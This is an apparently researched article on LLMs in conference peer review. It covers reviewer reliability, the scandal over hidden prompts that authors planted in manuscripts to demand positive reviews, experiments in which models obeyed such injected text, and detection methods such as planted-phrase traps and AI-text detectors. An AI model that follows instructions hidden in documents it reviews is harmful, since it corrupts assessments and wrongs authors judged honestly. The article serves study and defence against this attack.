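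Human reviewers agree with each other much less. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calculates the reliability of scores for 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.327, meaning that about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between papers and the rest from differences between reviewers. Averaging the roughly four reviews each paper received raised the reliability to 0.663.

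Yang and colleagues asked one model the same question repeatedly, while the ICLR figures compare different people, so the two kinds of figure measure different things. A fairer human equivalent would have one reviewer forget a paper and review it again. More importantly, a model's scores can be consistent and still be useless. A model that gave every paper a 7 would reproduce all of its scores but help nobody choose between papers, and models that recommend 99% of papers are close to this.

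Consistency can be a disadvantage when several reviewers of a paper use the same model. Averaging human reviews improves reliability because the reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Four reviews from one model share its blind spots, so averaging them improves reliability much less. The area chair sees four people agreeing and may become more confident without good reason. Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found excessive agreement among the AI reviewers, both about a single paper and across different papers, which they call a "hivemind effect".

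### An LLM that comments on the review

LLMs can also influence reviews without judging the paper. At ICLR 2025, researchers including James Zou of Stanford University ran a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which an LLM gave reviewers optional feedback on their reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews.

Revision made the reviews about 80 words longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised ones more informative, though evaluators may reward length for its own sake. Zhu and colleagues also report that reviewers engaged more during the rebuttal stage. Reviewers who revised were probably more conscientious than those who ignored the feedback, so the fairest comparison is between everyone offered feedback and everyone not offered it.

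Seventy-three per cent of the reviewers who received feedback changed nothing, perhaps because their reviews were already good, the feedback was poor or they were too busy to read it. In follow-up interviews, reviewers said they valued the saving in effort but worried about fairness and accountability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, Zou thinks that AI is good at spotting gaps and that judgement calls still need people.

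The trial shows that an LLM can lead some reviewers to write more useful reviews while they still make the assessment themselves. It didn't test what happens when reviewers let the LLM make the assessment.

### How to isolate delegated judgement

A better experiment would randomise what the LLM does instead of what a rule permits. In one group, reviewers would write their own reviews and finalise their scores before an LLM improved the wording. In the other, an LLM would read the paper and produce a review and a score, which the reviewer could change before submitting. Both groups would review the same papers. Since an LLM would work on the prose in both groups, a difference in scores would come from whether the reviewer or the LLM made the initial judgement.

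The hard part is getting reviewers to stick to their group. Kim and colleagues suggest that conferences provide their own LLM tools, which could record reviewers' prompts and the model's answers. These records would show how reviewers used the official tool, but not whether they also used ChatGPT in another window. A conference could pay a smaller number of reviewers to work in a supervised room, but they would be less representative of people who review at home when tired.

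If everyone complied, the experiment wouldn't need to be larger than the one at ICML. The comparison on 940 papers had an uncertainty of about 0.07 points in the average score difference. The uncertainty about the effect of delegation grew to half a point per review only because the rule changed so few reviews. With full compliance, it would stay at about 0.07 points.

The organisers could measure the effect on decisions without reviewers' cooperation. They could generate an LLM review for each paper and substitute it for one of the human reviews. One area chair would decide from the original set and another from the altered set, without knowing which was which, and only the decision based on the human reviews would count. They would need to repeat this with both generous and strict models, because averaging the results would hide the difference between Flash and Haiku.

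Measuring the effect on decisions would take more papers than measuring the effect on scores. If the two area chairs disagreed on 23% of papers, as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, it would take a thousand papers to measure the change in the acceptance rate to within about three percentage points, and almost nine thousand to measure it to within one. Area chairs who shared most of their reviews would probably disagree less often, so somewhat fewer papers might be enough. Some of the papers should also contain serious errors known to the organisers, because an LLM could cause more papers with such errors to be accepted without changing the overall acceptance rate.

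## Hidden prompts in manuscripts: the cases, the dispute and the effect

When a reviewer lets an LLM judge a paper, the author can try to influence the verdict directly by hiding prompts in the manuscript. At the start of July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported such prompts in 17 English-language preprints on arXiv, mostly in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore and Columbia University. Most of the prompts were simply instructions to give praise. One was an instruction to recommend the paper for its rigour and novelty.

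Two more counts followed within days. *Nature* found 18 preprints whose authors came from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The list of institutions is probably so much longer because Nikkei counted only lead authors. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, searched arXiv on 7 July and also found 18. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, sorts them into four types:

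| What the prompt asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review only | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| A review that follows a detailed outline | 3 |

The outlines listed strengths for the model to praise and trivial faults for it to mention, so that the review would look balanced and still argue for acceptance.

The 18 papers contain only six different wordings, one of which combines two of the others. Lin takes the repetition as a sign that authors copied the prompts from each other. *Nature* traced the idea to a November 2024 social-media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested that authors getting harsh reviews from LLMs could hide guidance for the model. The dates of the papers on Lin's list are consistent with that account. Their arXiv identifiers, which begin with the year and month of the first version, show that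 12 of the 18 date from 2025. The other six are older than Lorraine's post, but in each case Lin found the prompt in a revised version, which the authors could have uploaded after it.

### How common the practice is

Lin searched public papers for phrases that such prompts were likely to contain. This method misses prompts with other wording and papers whose authors removed the prompt before posting a preprint. It also can't reach the files on a conference's submission system, where a hidden prompt would take effect. Lin therefore calls the 18 papers a lower bound, not an estimate of how often authors hide prompts.

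The same searches found no hidden prompts on SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv or medRxiv, which host preprints in the social sciences, psychology, biology and medicine. A Google Scholar search found none in published, peer-reviewed papers. These results have the same limits as the arXiv count, and search engines may index the full text of some servers less thoroughly. Still, they suggest that the practice was concentrated in computer science, where authors knew how LLMs process a file and had probably seen Lorraine's post.

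At its September 2024 rate, arXiv would have received about 165,000 manuscripts between November 2024 and the end of June 2025. If a third of those were in computer science, which is probably a low guess, the 18 papers would be about one in 3,000 computer science manuscripts. Even if the searches missed nine cases out of ten, the share would be about one in 300.

Searches by other methods found more cases. After the news broke, ICML's organisers checked papers submitted to their 2025 conference and found "a handful" of cases among the accepted ones. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a program for finding hidden prompts, reports more preprints containing them, including one that appeared to be under review for a computational linguistics venue. Its tests also found hidden prompts in doctoral theses and many CVs. In almost all of the CVs, the prompt instructed the LLM to recommend hiring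 the candidate.

A systematic count would require a conference to scan every submission for hidden prompts and publish the result. ICLR came closest to being able to do this in 2026, when it ran automated checks on every submission. But its retrospective describes checks for LLM-generated text and nonexistent references, and gives no figure for authors' hidden prompts. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview from September, likewise establishes only that attempts have appeared in public manuscripts. Nobody yet knows whether the publicity in 2025 discouraged authors from hiding prompts or taught more of them to do it.

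### What happened to the papers

An associate professor at KAIST who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the prompt was inappropriate and that the authors would withdraw the paper from ICML 2025. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts and would draw up guidelines on the use of AI. The NUS paper had six authors, five at NUS and one at Yale. They withdrew it from peer review, and a corrected version replaced the one on arXiv, according to CNA's *NUS researchers tried to influence AI-generated peer reviews*. NUS promised to handle the matter under its misconduct policies, The Star reported in *‘Give a positive review’* (2025).

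In several cases one author apparently acted alone. The lead author of two of the preprints published an apology, *Official Statements on the Recent Incidents Involving My Preprints*, which takes sole responsibility and says that the co-authors on one paper knew nothing about the prompt. Frank Rudzicz, a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada whose name was on two other papers, told the statistician Andrew Gelman that a co-author had inserted the prompts without his knowledge (Wu, 2025, *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*). Such claims are convenient and hard to check, but they are plausible because co-authors read a draft on a screen or on paper, where hidden text doesn't show.

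DocCheck's *Positive Reviews* reported that Dalhousie and the Stevens Institute of Technology were considering disciplinary action. ICML was more lenient and did not reject the handful of accepted papers that contained hidden prompts. It had learned of the prompts after making its decisions, about a week before the conference. The organisers explain in *Publication Ethics* that rejection would have been too severe at that point, since the authors had probably already booked their travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board and oversight committee.

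ICML's decision suggests the organisers were more worried about the attempt than its result. ICML had banned LLM-written reviews, so the prompts should have had no effect. But the organisers did not say they had checked whether an LLM wrote any of these papers' reviews, so it's possible that a prompt helped one of the papers get accepted.

### Cheating or a trap for lazy reviewers

The dispute is about whether authors are excused for hiding prompts because reviewers who paste a paper into an LLM are often breaking a rule themselves. A Waseda professor who had co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the prompt was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The professor argued that since many conferences forbid reviewers to use LLMs this way, text that only an LLM would normally read serves as a check on them.

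Others consider the hidden prompts cheating. Gelman used that word, though he found the temptation understandable. Satoshi Tanaka, an expert on research integrity at Kyoto Pharmaceutical University, called the Waseda defence a "poor excuse". He said that if a journal accepted such a paper on the advice of reviewers who relied entirely on AI, this would be a form of "peer review rigging", according to a Japan Times report excerpted in *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (Price, 2025).

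Concealment is weaker evidence of bad intent than critics sometimes suggest, because prompts meant to catch reviewers using LLMs also have to be hidden. Organisers of NeurIPS 2026 hid such prompts in the papers they sent to reviewers, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes. The content of the instruction distinguishes these prompts from ones meant to win a better review. The NeurIPS instructions tell an LLM to use certain telltale phrases, which reveal that an LLM wrote the review without helping the paper's score.

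All 18 prompts on Lin's list would have helped the author, which Lin argues is hard to reconcile with the defence that they were a neutral test of reviewers. A real trap, in Lin's example, might make the LLM review a completely different paper. The three detailed outlines damage the defence most. They would produce a review with a plausible mix of strengths and small weaknesses, making it harder for an area chair to notice anything wrong, whereas someone trying to expose a lazy reviewer would want the problem to be easy to notice.

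A hidden prompt that demands praise would also be a poor way to detect LLM-written reviews. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that 43% of human reviewers' first scores at ICLR 2024 were favourable. Suppose that LLMs write 20 of every 100 reviews and always obey the prompt, while 43% of the 80 human reviews are favourable. About 54 reviews would then be favourable, and people would have written 34 of them, so an author could hardly accuse a reviewer on that basis. ICML's hidden phrases, by contrast, almost never flag a human-written review.

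For the trap to serve its purpose, an author would also have to report the reviewer, which means asking the organisers to throw out a review that recommends acceptance. Neither Nikkei Asia nor Wu mentions anyone who did so.

Self-protection is a better defence of the hidden prompts. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had received a review that still contained ChatGPT's offer of an improved version. He told The Register, in remarks that Smithsonian magazine repeats, that he first thought the hidden prompts were brilliant. If someone uploads a paper to a chatbot and the result is negative, he said, an algorithm has badly damaged a researcher's career. Lorraine's post also reads more like self-protection than a plan to catch anyone, since it begins with authors who are getting harsh reviews.

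Poisot is right that these authors have a grievance. A reviewer who delegates the judgement denies them the assessment they were entitled to, and they may be unable to prove it. But demanding praise does more than undo that harm. It gives a bad paper the same boost as a good one, and takes a place from somebody whose paper an honest reviewer would have preferred. An author who wanted only protection could have asked the model to decline to review the paper. The CVs in *PhantomLint* also make explanations based on principle, such as enforcing a ban on AI reviews, less likely, because job applicants use much the same kind of instruction without any such ban to enforce.

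The trap defence also assumes that LLM use is against the rules, which depends on the venue. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals, in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. A reviewer for one of the permissive journals might follow the rules in having an LLM summarise the paper before reading it, and still be misled because the hidden prompt slanted the summary.

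Researchers disagree about how serious the offence is. Gitanjali Yadav, a biologist at India's National Institute of Plant Genome Research, told *Nature* that such prompts should count as academic misconduct. Lin prefers the milder term "questionable research practice". US research authorities reserve "misconduct" for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and the copied wordings suggest that some authors naively followed an example without much thought. With Lin's term, critics can condemn the act without having to establish the author's intent. The term may be too mild for the detailed outlines, whose purpose is hard to misunderstand even for someone who copied them.

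### What the conferences decided

In July 2025, ICML declared that hiding a prompt in a paper to get a favourable review from an LLM is scientific misconduct. The organisers added that the ban on LLM-written reviews is no excuse, just as an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They explicitly accepted hidden prompts meant to detect LLM use.

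The comparison with bribery explains why a failed attempt should count as misconduct and why the reviewer's misconduct doesn't excuse the author's. The comparison isn't perfect, because a bribe corrupts a reviewer who might otherwise have judged honestly, while a hidden prompt works only on one who has already handed the judgement to a machine.

ICLR reached the same verdict for its 2026 conference, but for a different reason. Its program chairs reasoned that an author who plants such a prompt is asking for a positive review. If an LLM writes one and the reviewer submits it, the chairs treat the exchange as collusion and hold both the author and the reviewer accountable. They treat a prompt that fails as attempted collusion. Either violates the conference's code of ethics and can lead to desk rejection.

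"Collusion" is an odd word here, since the author and reviewer have never been in touch and the reviewer doesn't know about the request. The chairs use it because they hold reviewers responsible for whatever their LLM writes. This has a practical advantage over blaming only the author, because a reviewer who pastes in an LLM's answer now risks punishment for the author's trick as well. It also gives authors less reason to act against such reviewers themselves.

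ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* for 2026 forbids any attempt to manipulate LLMs by inserting text into a paper. The organisers may desk-reject every submission by an author of the offending paper, even if some of that paper's authors did not know about the prompt. They also keep a list of people who break the ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

This is hard on people in the position Rudzicz describes. A professor with ten submissions could lose all ten because a student on one of them copied a line from social media, which would also hurt the co-authors on the other nine. The rule uses the word "may", so the organisers can be lenient. But without such a rule, a group could always blame its most junior member, and senior authors would have little reason to check the file submitted under their names.

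The 2026 rules no longer mention an exception for authors who only want to detect LLM use, so it is unclear whether a neutral marker counts as manipulation, and an author would be unwise to try one. Authors also have less need to, because ICML now runs its own test on reviewers. In March 2026, ICML announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it had punished 398 reciprocal reviewers for breaking rules they had agreed to.

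### What happened when models read the prompts

None of the July 2025 reports established whether the prompts had worked on a real review. To test how they might work, Janis Keuper, a machine-learning researcher at Offenburg University in Germany, imitated a careless reviewer who gives an LLM the paper and copies its answers into the review form.

Keuper drew 1,000 papers at random from the submissions to ICLR 2024 and had ten models review each of them. The models received the text of the paper, the conference's review form, and a warning that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions and that an accepted paper must be outstanding. The form allowed six ratings, from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept), and Keuper counted a 6 (borderline accept) or higher as favourable.

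Each model worked under three conditions. In one, the paper had no added text. In the others, a short passage told the model either that the paper was very good and deserved high scores, or that it was very bad and deserved low ones. The last three columns below show the share of favourable ratings:

| Model | Invalid ratings | No added text | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
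| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

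The first five models filled in the form correctly every time, and the added text almost completely controlled their verdicts. The unfavourable condition shows this more clearly, because Mistral Medium already approved 99% of the papers and its rate could hardly rise. Two sentences of added text cut that rate to zero, so its rating no longer depended on the research.

The last three models barely reacted to the hidden prompts, but they also often gave ratings that the form doesn't allow, most commonly a 4, so they were ignoring the reviewer's instructions as well as the author's. Keuper speculates that models are easy to manipulate because they follow instructions precisely. If so, the models most useful to a reviewer who delegates the work were also the easiest to influence, at least in 2025.

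Keuper also compared the text of the reviews by converting passages into lists of numbers that lie close together when the passages have similar meanings. The added text hardly affected the models' summaries, but it changed the strengths and weaknesses they listed. The favourable text moved these somewhat closer to the human reviewers' points, so an area chair who compared such a review with the human ones would have little reason to find it strange.

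These results are limited as evidence about real reviewing. The models may have seen some of ICLR's published papers and reviews in training, though Keuper thinks this is negligible beside such large shifts. More important, Keuper added the passages to text that the models received directly. A reviewer would upload a PDF, and the hidden text might be lost in the process. In a separate check, ChatGPT picked up hidden text from an uploaded file, but Google's Gemini chat service did not. The Gemini results therefore show what those models would do with the text, not what would have happened to a reviewer who used Google's website at the time.

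### How much an author gains

Among the five models that completed the form correctly, the average share of favourable ratings rose from 85% to almost 100%, or about 15 percentage points. A hidden prompt helps only if the reviewer lets a model decide the rating. Pangram labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews fully AI-generated. If a model decided the rating in all of them, which is probably an overestimate, and reviewers used the five models equally, the prompt would raise the chance of a favourable score by about 3 percentage points per review (0.21 × 15). That is a small gain for an author who risks having every submission rejected.

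Keuper similarly concludes that authors facing LLM reviewers don't need to break the rules, because the models will mostly review their papers favorably anyway. This also weakens the case for hidden prompts as self-protection, since harsh LLM reviews seem to be the exception.

But the share of favourable ratings doesn't reflect the whole gain, because it stays the same when a rating rises from 6 to 8, a change that could matter a great deal for a borderline paper. Lin cites an earlier study by Rui Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. If one of a paper's four reviews rose by that much, the paper's average would rise by about 0.66 points. At ICLR 2026, accepted papers averaged 1.43 points more than rejected ones, so a single manipulated review could close almost half of that gap.

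The gain also depends on the model. GPT-5-mini's favourable ratings rose from 54% to 100%, a much bigger change than for the other models. A prompt that worked on Anthropic's Haiku, the strictest of the six reviewer models compared earlier, could have a very large effect. But Keuper didn't test any of Anthropic's models, and the study doesn't show whether strict models are harder to manipulate.

The effect of a hidden prompt may also depend on what the reviewer asks for. In an informal test, Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or for critical comments. If that holds, a reviewer who wants help finding faults would still get it. But Lin's published example comes from Gemini, the service that ignored hidden text in Keuper's check, so the model may never have received the prompt. A list of criticisms also doesn't guarantee an honest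 score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* notes that an LLM can recognise the same weakness and still give it less weight in the overall judgement.

### Whether newer models still obey

The models Keuper tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since had good reason to make theirs more resistant. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on the models that reviewers use in late 2026. At ICML 2026, the organisers' own hidden instructions led LLMs to put chosen phrases into about 1,800 reviews, so some models in use in early 2026 still followed hidden text in a PDF. This evidence is indirect, because including a harmless phrase is less serious than inflating a score, and a model could be trained to refuse to inflate scores but still include the phrase.

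A good result for one model wouldn't be conclusive either. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* points out that a reviewer model that resists manipulation in one setting may fail to resist it with a different prompt or different software around it. A conference that runs its own reviewing system can test that exact system in advance, but it can't test whatever AI tools its reviewers use on their own.

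An author who hides a prompt is usually counting on a reviewer to break the rules or rely too much on an LLM. But at AAAI's 2026 conference, every paper got an official LLM review, so the author could be certain that a model would read the paper. AAAI limited the harm a hidden prompt could do by having the system produce summaries and technical criticism but no score.

Authors can also raise the score an LLM reviewer gives a paper by rewriting the paper without changing its scientific content. The same overview cites a 2026 experiment in which this raised scores by an average of 0.45 points, about a sixth of the rise that Ye and colleagues got from injected text. Rewriting breaks no rule against hidden prompts, and a search for hidden text would not detect it.

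## How conferences detect and punish violations

Punishment can restore trust only if conferences catch a good share of violators and rarely accuse anyone else. For their 2026 conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS each tried a different method. ICML banned some reviewers from using LLMs, and it planted phrases to catch those who did. ICLR allowed LLMs but required people to disclose their use, and it punished people for the errors they let through. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on manuscripts in its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new results.

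### ICML's planted phrases

ICML's ban applied to reviewers who had agreed to it. The organisers asked reviewers beforehand which rule they preferred, and did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the looser one. ICML's *LLM Policy* required authors who wanted their papers reviewed without LLMs to be willing to review without them too. Kim and colleagues write that reviewers saw their rule on every paper they received. Even so, 9.7% of those who answered the question in the July survey said they weren't sure which rule they had been under.

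For the hidden-phrase test, the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for LLMs to include both phrases in the review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. A person checked every flagged review to rule out cases where the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

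The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so a human reviewer who happens to use two of the phrases has about a 1 in 14.4 billion chance of using the pair drawn for that paper.

A long review might contain more than two of the phrases. If people wrote all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban and each review contained eight phrases from the dictionary, each would contain 28 pairs. The chance of even one false match in the whole conference would then be about 53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion, or 1 in 10,000. ICML states the same probability, 0.0001, for the real reviews. The eight phrases are an assumption, but they show how a figure that small can arise. If the organisers had used only one phrase per paper, and each review contained just one dictionary phrase, they would have had about a one in four chance of accusing somebody innocent.

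*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method and explains why a random draw supports an accusation better than a judgement of style does. A style detector's error rate is an average over many writers, so even a detector with a low error rate may flag every review by someone who naturally writes like an LLM.

ICML's organisers drew the phrases independently of what the reviewer wrote, so the chance of a false match depends only on how many dictionary phrases the review contains, which the organisers can count. They make a new draw for each paper, including for reviewers with unusual writing habits. Rao and colleagues tried their version of the test on more than ten thousand reviews and got no false positives.

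A match is therefore very strong evidence that the reviewer gave the paper to an LLM and used some of the output, but it doesn't establish whether the reviewer or the LLM judged the paper. ICML accordingly states only that the flagged reviewers broke a rule they had accepted, and says it is not judging their intentions or the quality of their reviews.

ICML's organisers say the test isn't hard to get around, especially since it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and that it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If the 22.5% who admitted in the survey to using an LLM were typical, ICML caught about one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban, or fewer if some respondents didn't admit it. Many of those it missed had probably used an LLM only for polishing.

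### Rejecting papers for their authors' reviewing

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and ICML deleted those reviews. ICML also removed the 51 reviewers who each had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted their remaining reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under review, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 submissions that depended on them, about 2% of all submissions.

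*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, had warned authors that reviewers who failed in their duties might lose all their papers. The actual penalty seems to have been milder, because it covered only submissions for which the offender was the designated reciprocal reviewer.

The argument for this penalty is that a conference reviews each paper in exchange for its authors' reviewing. An author who hands that work to an LLM after promising not to has used other reviewers' time without contributing their own. Losing a paper is also a stronger deterrent than removal from the reviewer pool, which would hardly deter such people because many never wanted to review.

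But the penalty also hurts co-authors who did nothing wrong and may not have known which rule their colleague was under. A doctoral student can lose months because a supervisor submitted a machine-written review. The penalty doesn't depend on the paper's quality. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them.

The penalty also wasted reviewers' work, because some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. At an average of 3.8 reviews per paper, this could be up to 1,900 reviews. Area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews, and the organisers warned them that reviewers who had just had a paper rejected might stop responding.

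Banning the offender's own submissions the following year would be fairer to co-authors, who could plan around the ban, but it would deter people less if they expected to have left the field or to have nothing ready by then. ICML's penalty punished other people as well as the offending reviewer. It is still easier to defend than it would be with a weaker test, because the organisers could be almost certain they had identified the right reviewer.

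The test can enforce only a complete ban. ICML took no action on the reviews the test flagged under the looser rule, presumably because those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM for some purposes, so a match didn't prove a violation.

### ICLR's search for errors

ICLR's policy for 2026 required people to disclose any use of LLMs and held them responsible for whatever they submitted, but it didn't prohibit particular uses. On 19 November 2025, after authors complained about LLM-generated papers and poor reviews, ICLR (2025) announced that it would enforce this policy by desk-rejecting papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use, false claims or invented references. Reviewers whose reviews had such faults could have their own submissions rejected.

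The organisers planned to use AI-text detectors only to decide where area chairs should look. Because detectors make mistakes, the organisers would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a violation. Authors could also report a bad review in a confidential message, with proof of the review's errors.

According to the later retrospective, ICLR's enforcement against authors concentrated on references to publications that don't exist. A program extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a real paper's non-English title into English. Area chairs and then program chairs checked the flagged references, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference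 and let the authors appeal.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, about 4% of the total. The retrospective attributes part of this unusually high number to invented references but doesn't say how many papers had them. It also doesn't say how many reviewers the conference removed, or whether any reviewer had their own paper rejected for writing a bad review. These omissions are disappointing because ICLR had promised in its November post to give a transparent update on both the rejected papers and the irresponsible reviewers. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell how likely reviewers were to be punished.

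ICLR's organisers concluded that detectors are "far from perfect" and that it would be wrong to penalise reviewers for using an LLM to help with the writing if their judgements were reasonable. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews would not review for ICLR again. The organisers also judged that the final programme met the conference's usual standards, but they offered no independent check of this.

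An invented reference is good evidence because anyone can check whether the cited work exists, without judging the paper's writing style. It is a fault whether a person or an LLM made it up. The penalty also encourages authors to check their references, since that is the simplest way to avoid it.

Searching for nonexistent references finds only one kind of fault, and not the most important one for soundness. It would have missed two problems in the AI Scientist paper that passed workshop review. The paper cited a real textbook for an idea that came from elsewhere, and more than half of its test data also appeared in its training data.

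### The detector at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS position paper track allowed authors to use AI in their research but required them to write the paper substantially themselves. They could use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes to the text. Authors had to declare how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs argued that AI-generated prose can be slick but differ from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves the checking to reviewers.

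The chairs then ran Pangram on the submissions, and 273 of 969 (28.2%) scored 100%. Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates as having a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper could score 100% and still have human-written sentences in every window.

NeurIPS compared this with papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. None of 159 FAccT papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or higher. This is reassuring, but a sample that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of around 2%, which would mean about 18 wrongly suspected submissions to the track. The comparison also leaves out text that people wrote and then polished with AI, as does Pangram's own control on ICLR's 2022 reviews.

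The chairs next shortened the windows to about 100 words, so that a brief AI passage would not get a long stretch of human text flagged as AI-written. This cut the share of submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%, though the detector also missed more AI text. Ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test had all scored 100% with the longer windows, but three of them scored below 90% with the shorter ones.

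They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but it did flag the clearly forbidden uses, such as passages GPT-5.5 wrote from a one-sentence plan. When GPT-5.5 completed a human passage, Pangram never flagged the result if the model had written 20% or less of it. But with only ten passages, Pangram would have about a 6% chance of flagging none even if it wrongly flagged a quarter of permitted edits.

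The chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%), normally without appeal:

| Pangram score | Further evidence | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use or left out the declaration | 22 |

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% with no other evidence against them. Their authors had until 15 June 2026 to produce a version history with a draft from before they used AI and show that the AI edits had added no new substance. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many succeeded.

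The 79 rejections in the middle row are the hardest to defend. Authors might get a chance to explain one paper that scored 85%, while another with the same score was rejected outright because one of its authors had a different paper rejected. A pattern across submissions is relevant evidence, particularly when someone submits many papers alone. It would also have been a good reason to ask that author for drafts before rejecting anything.

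### Who the detector might wrong

An author whose paper the track rejected complained on Reddit that the chairs had relied on an uncalibrated commercial detector. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, an automated summary of the post, reports that the author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%. The author did not claim that these scores proved the chairs had used AI. It's unclear which window size the author used, and none of the scores would have led to rejection unless the declaration was missing or false. Even so, if people wrote those papers unaided, Pangram makes far more mistakes than its advertised error rate suggests.

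Wrongful flagging is a more serious concern for polished text than for purely human text, since an independent test found that Pangram marks about 3% of LLM-polished reviews as AI. Saha and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the NeurIPS rejections. Most reviews in their test fit into a single window of text, whereas a paper has many, and NeurIPS rejected papers only when at least half of the windows looked AI-generated. If Pangram had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each window, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of it flagging five or more windows in a ten-window paper would be about 1 in 185,000.

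But the mistakes may not be independent. If an author's style triggers the detector on page one, it will probably do so on page nine too. ICML avoided this problem by drawing its phrases at random. Saha and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how strong the effect is. They also found that Pangram marked at least 1% of human reviews as AI after the reviews were machine-translated out of English and back, so authors who write in another language and translate their work may be at greater risk.

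### Punishing style instead of quality

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the sentences. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, uses a simple model to ask when that justifies rejection. Some authors think and write for themselves. Others leave both the thinking and the writing to AI. A further group has its own ideas but gets AI to write them up. If the detector is very accurate, it flags almost everyone in the last two groups and almost nobody in the first, so:

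share of flagged papers without human thinking ≈ B ÷ (B + C)

Here B is the share of all authors who have AI do the thinking, and C is the share who have it do only the writing. Rejecting a paper on the detector's result alone makes sense if this fraction is greater than the harm of rejecting an acceptable paper divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of accepting a bad one.

Jessica guesses that B is 40% and C is 20%, so two-thirds of flagged papers would lack human thinking. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing a bad one, the threshold is also two-thirds, and the decision could go either way. If C is 25% instead, the fraction falls to 62% and the conference shouldn't reject on a flag alone. It also shouldn't if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, because the threshold then rises to 75%. Jessica admits nobody knows the real shares, but still thinks the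 flood of questionable AI-generated papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI.

The NeurIPS chairs would reject the model's premise that authors who supply their own ideas are innocent, because their rule banned AI-written papers regardless of who had the ideas. They concede that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from the rest, but argue that those authors, not the reviewers, should have to prove they used it responsibly. This is a reasonable demand for position papers, where the argument is the whole contribution and authors can keep their drafts. It would be much harder to justify for a paper whose value lies in a proof or an experiment.

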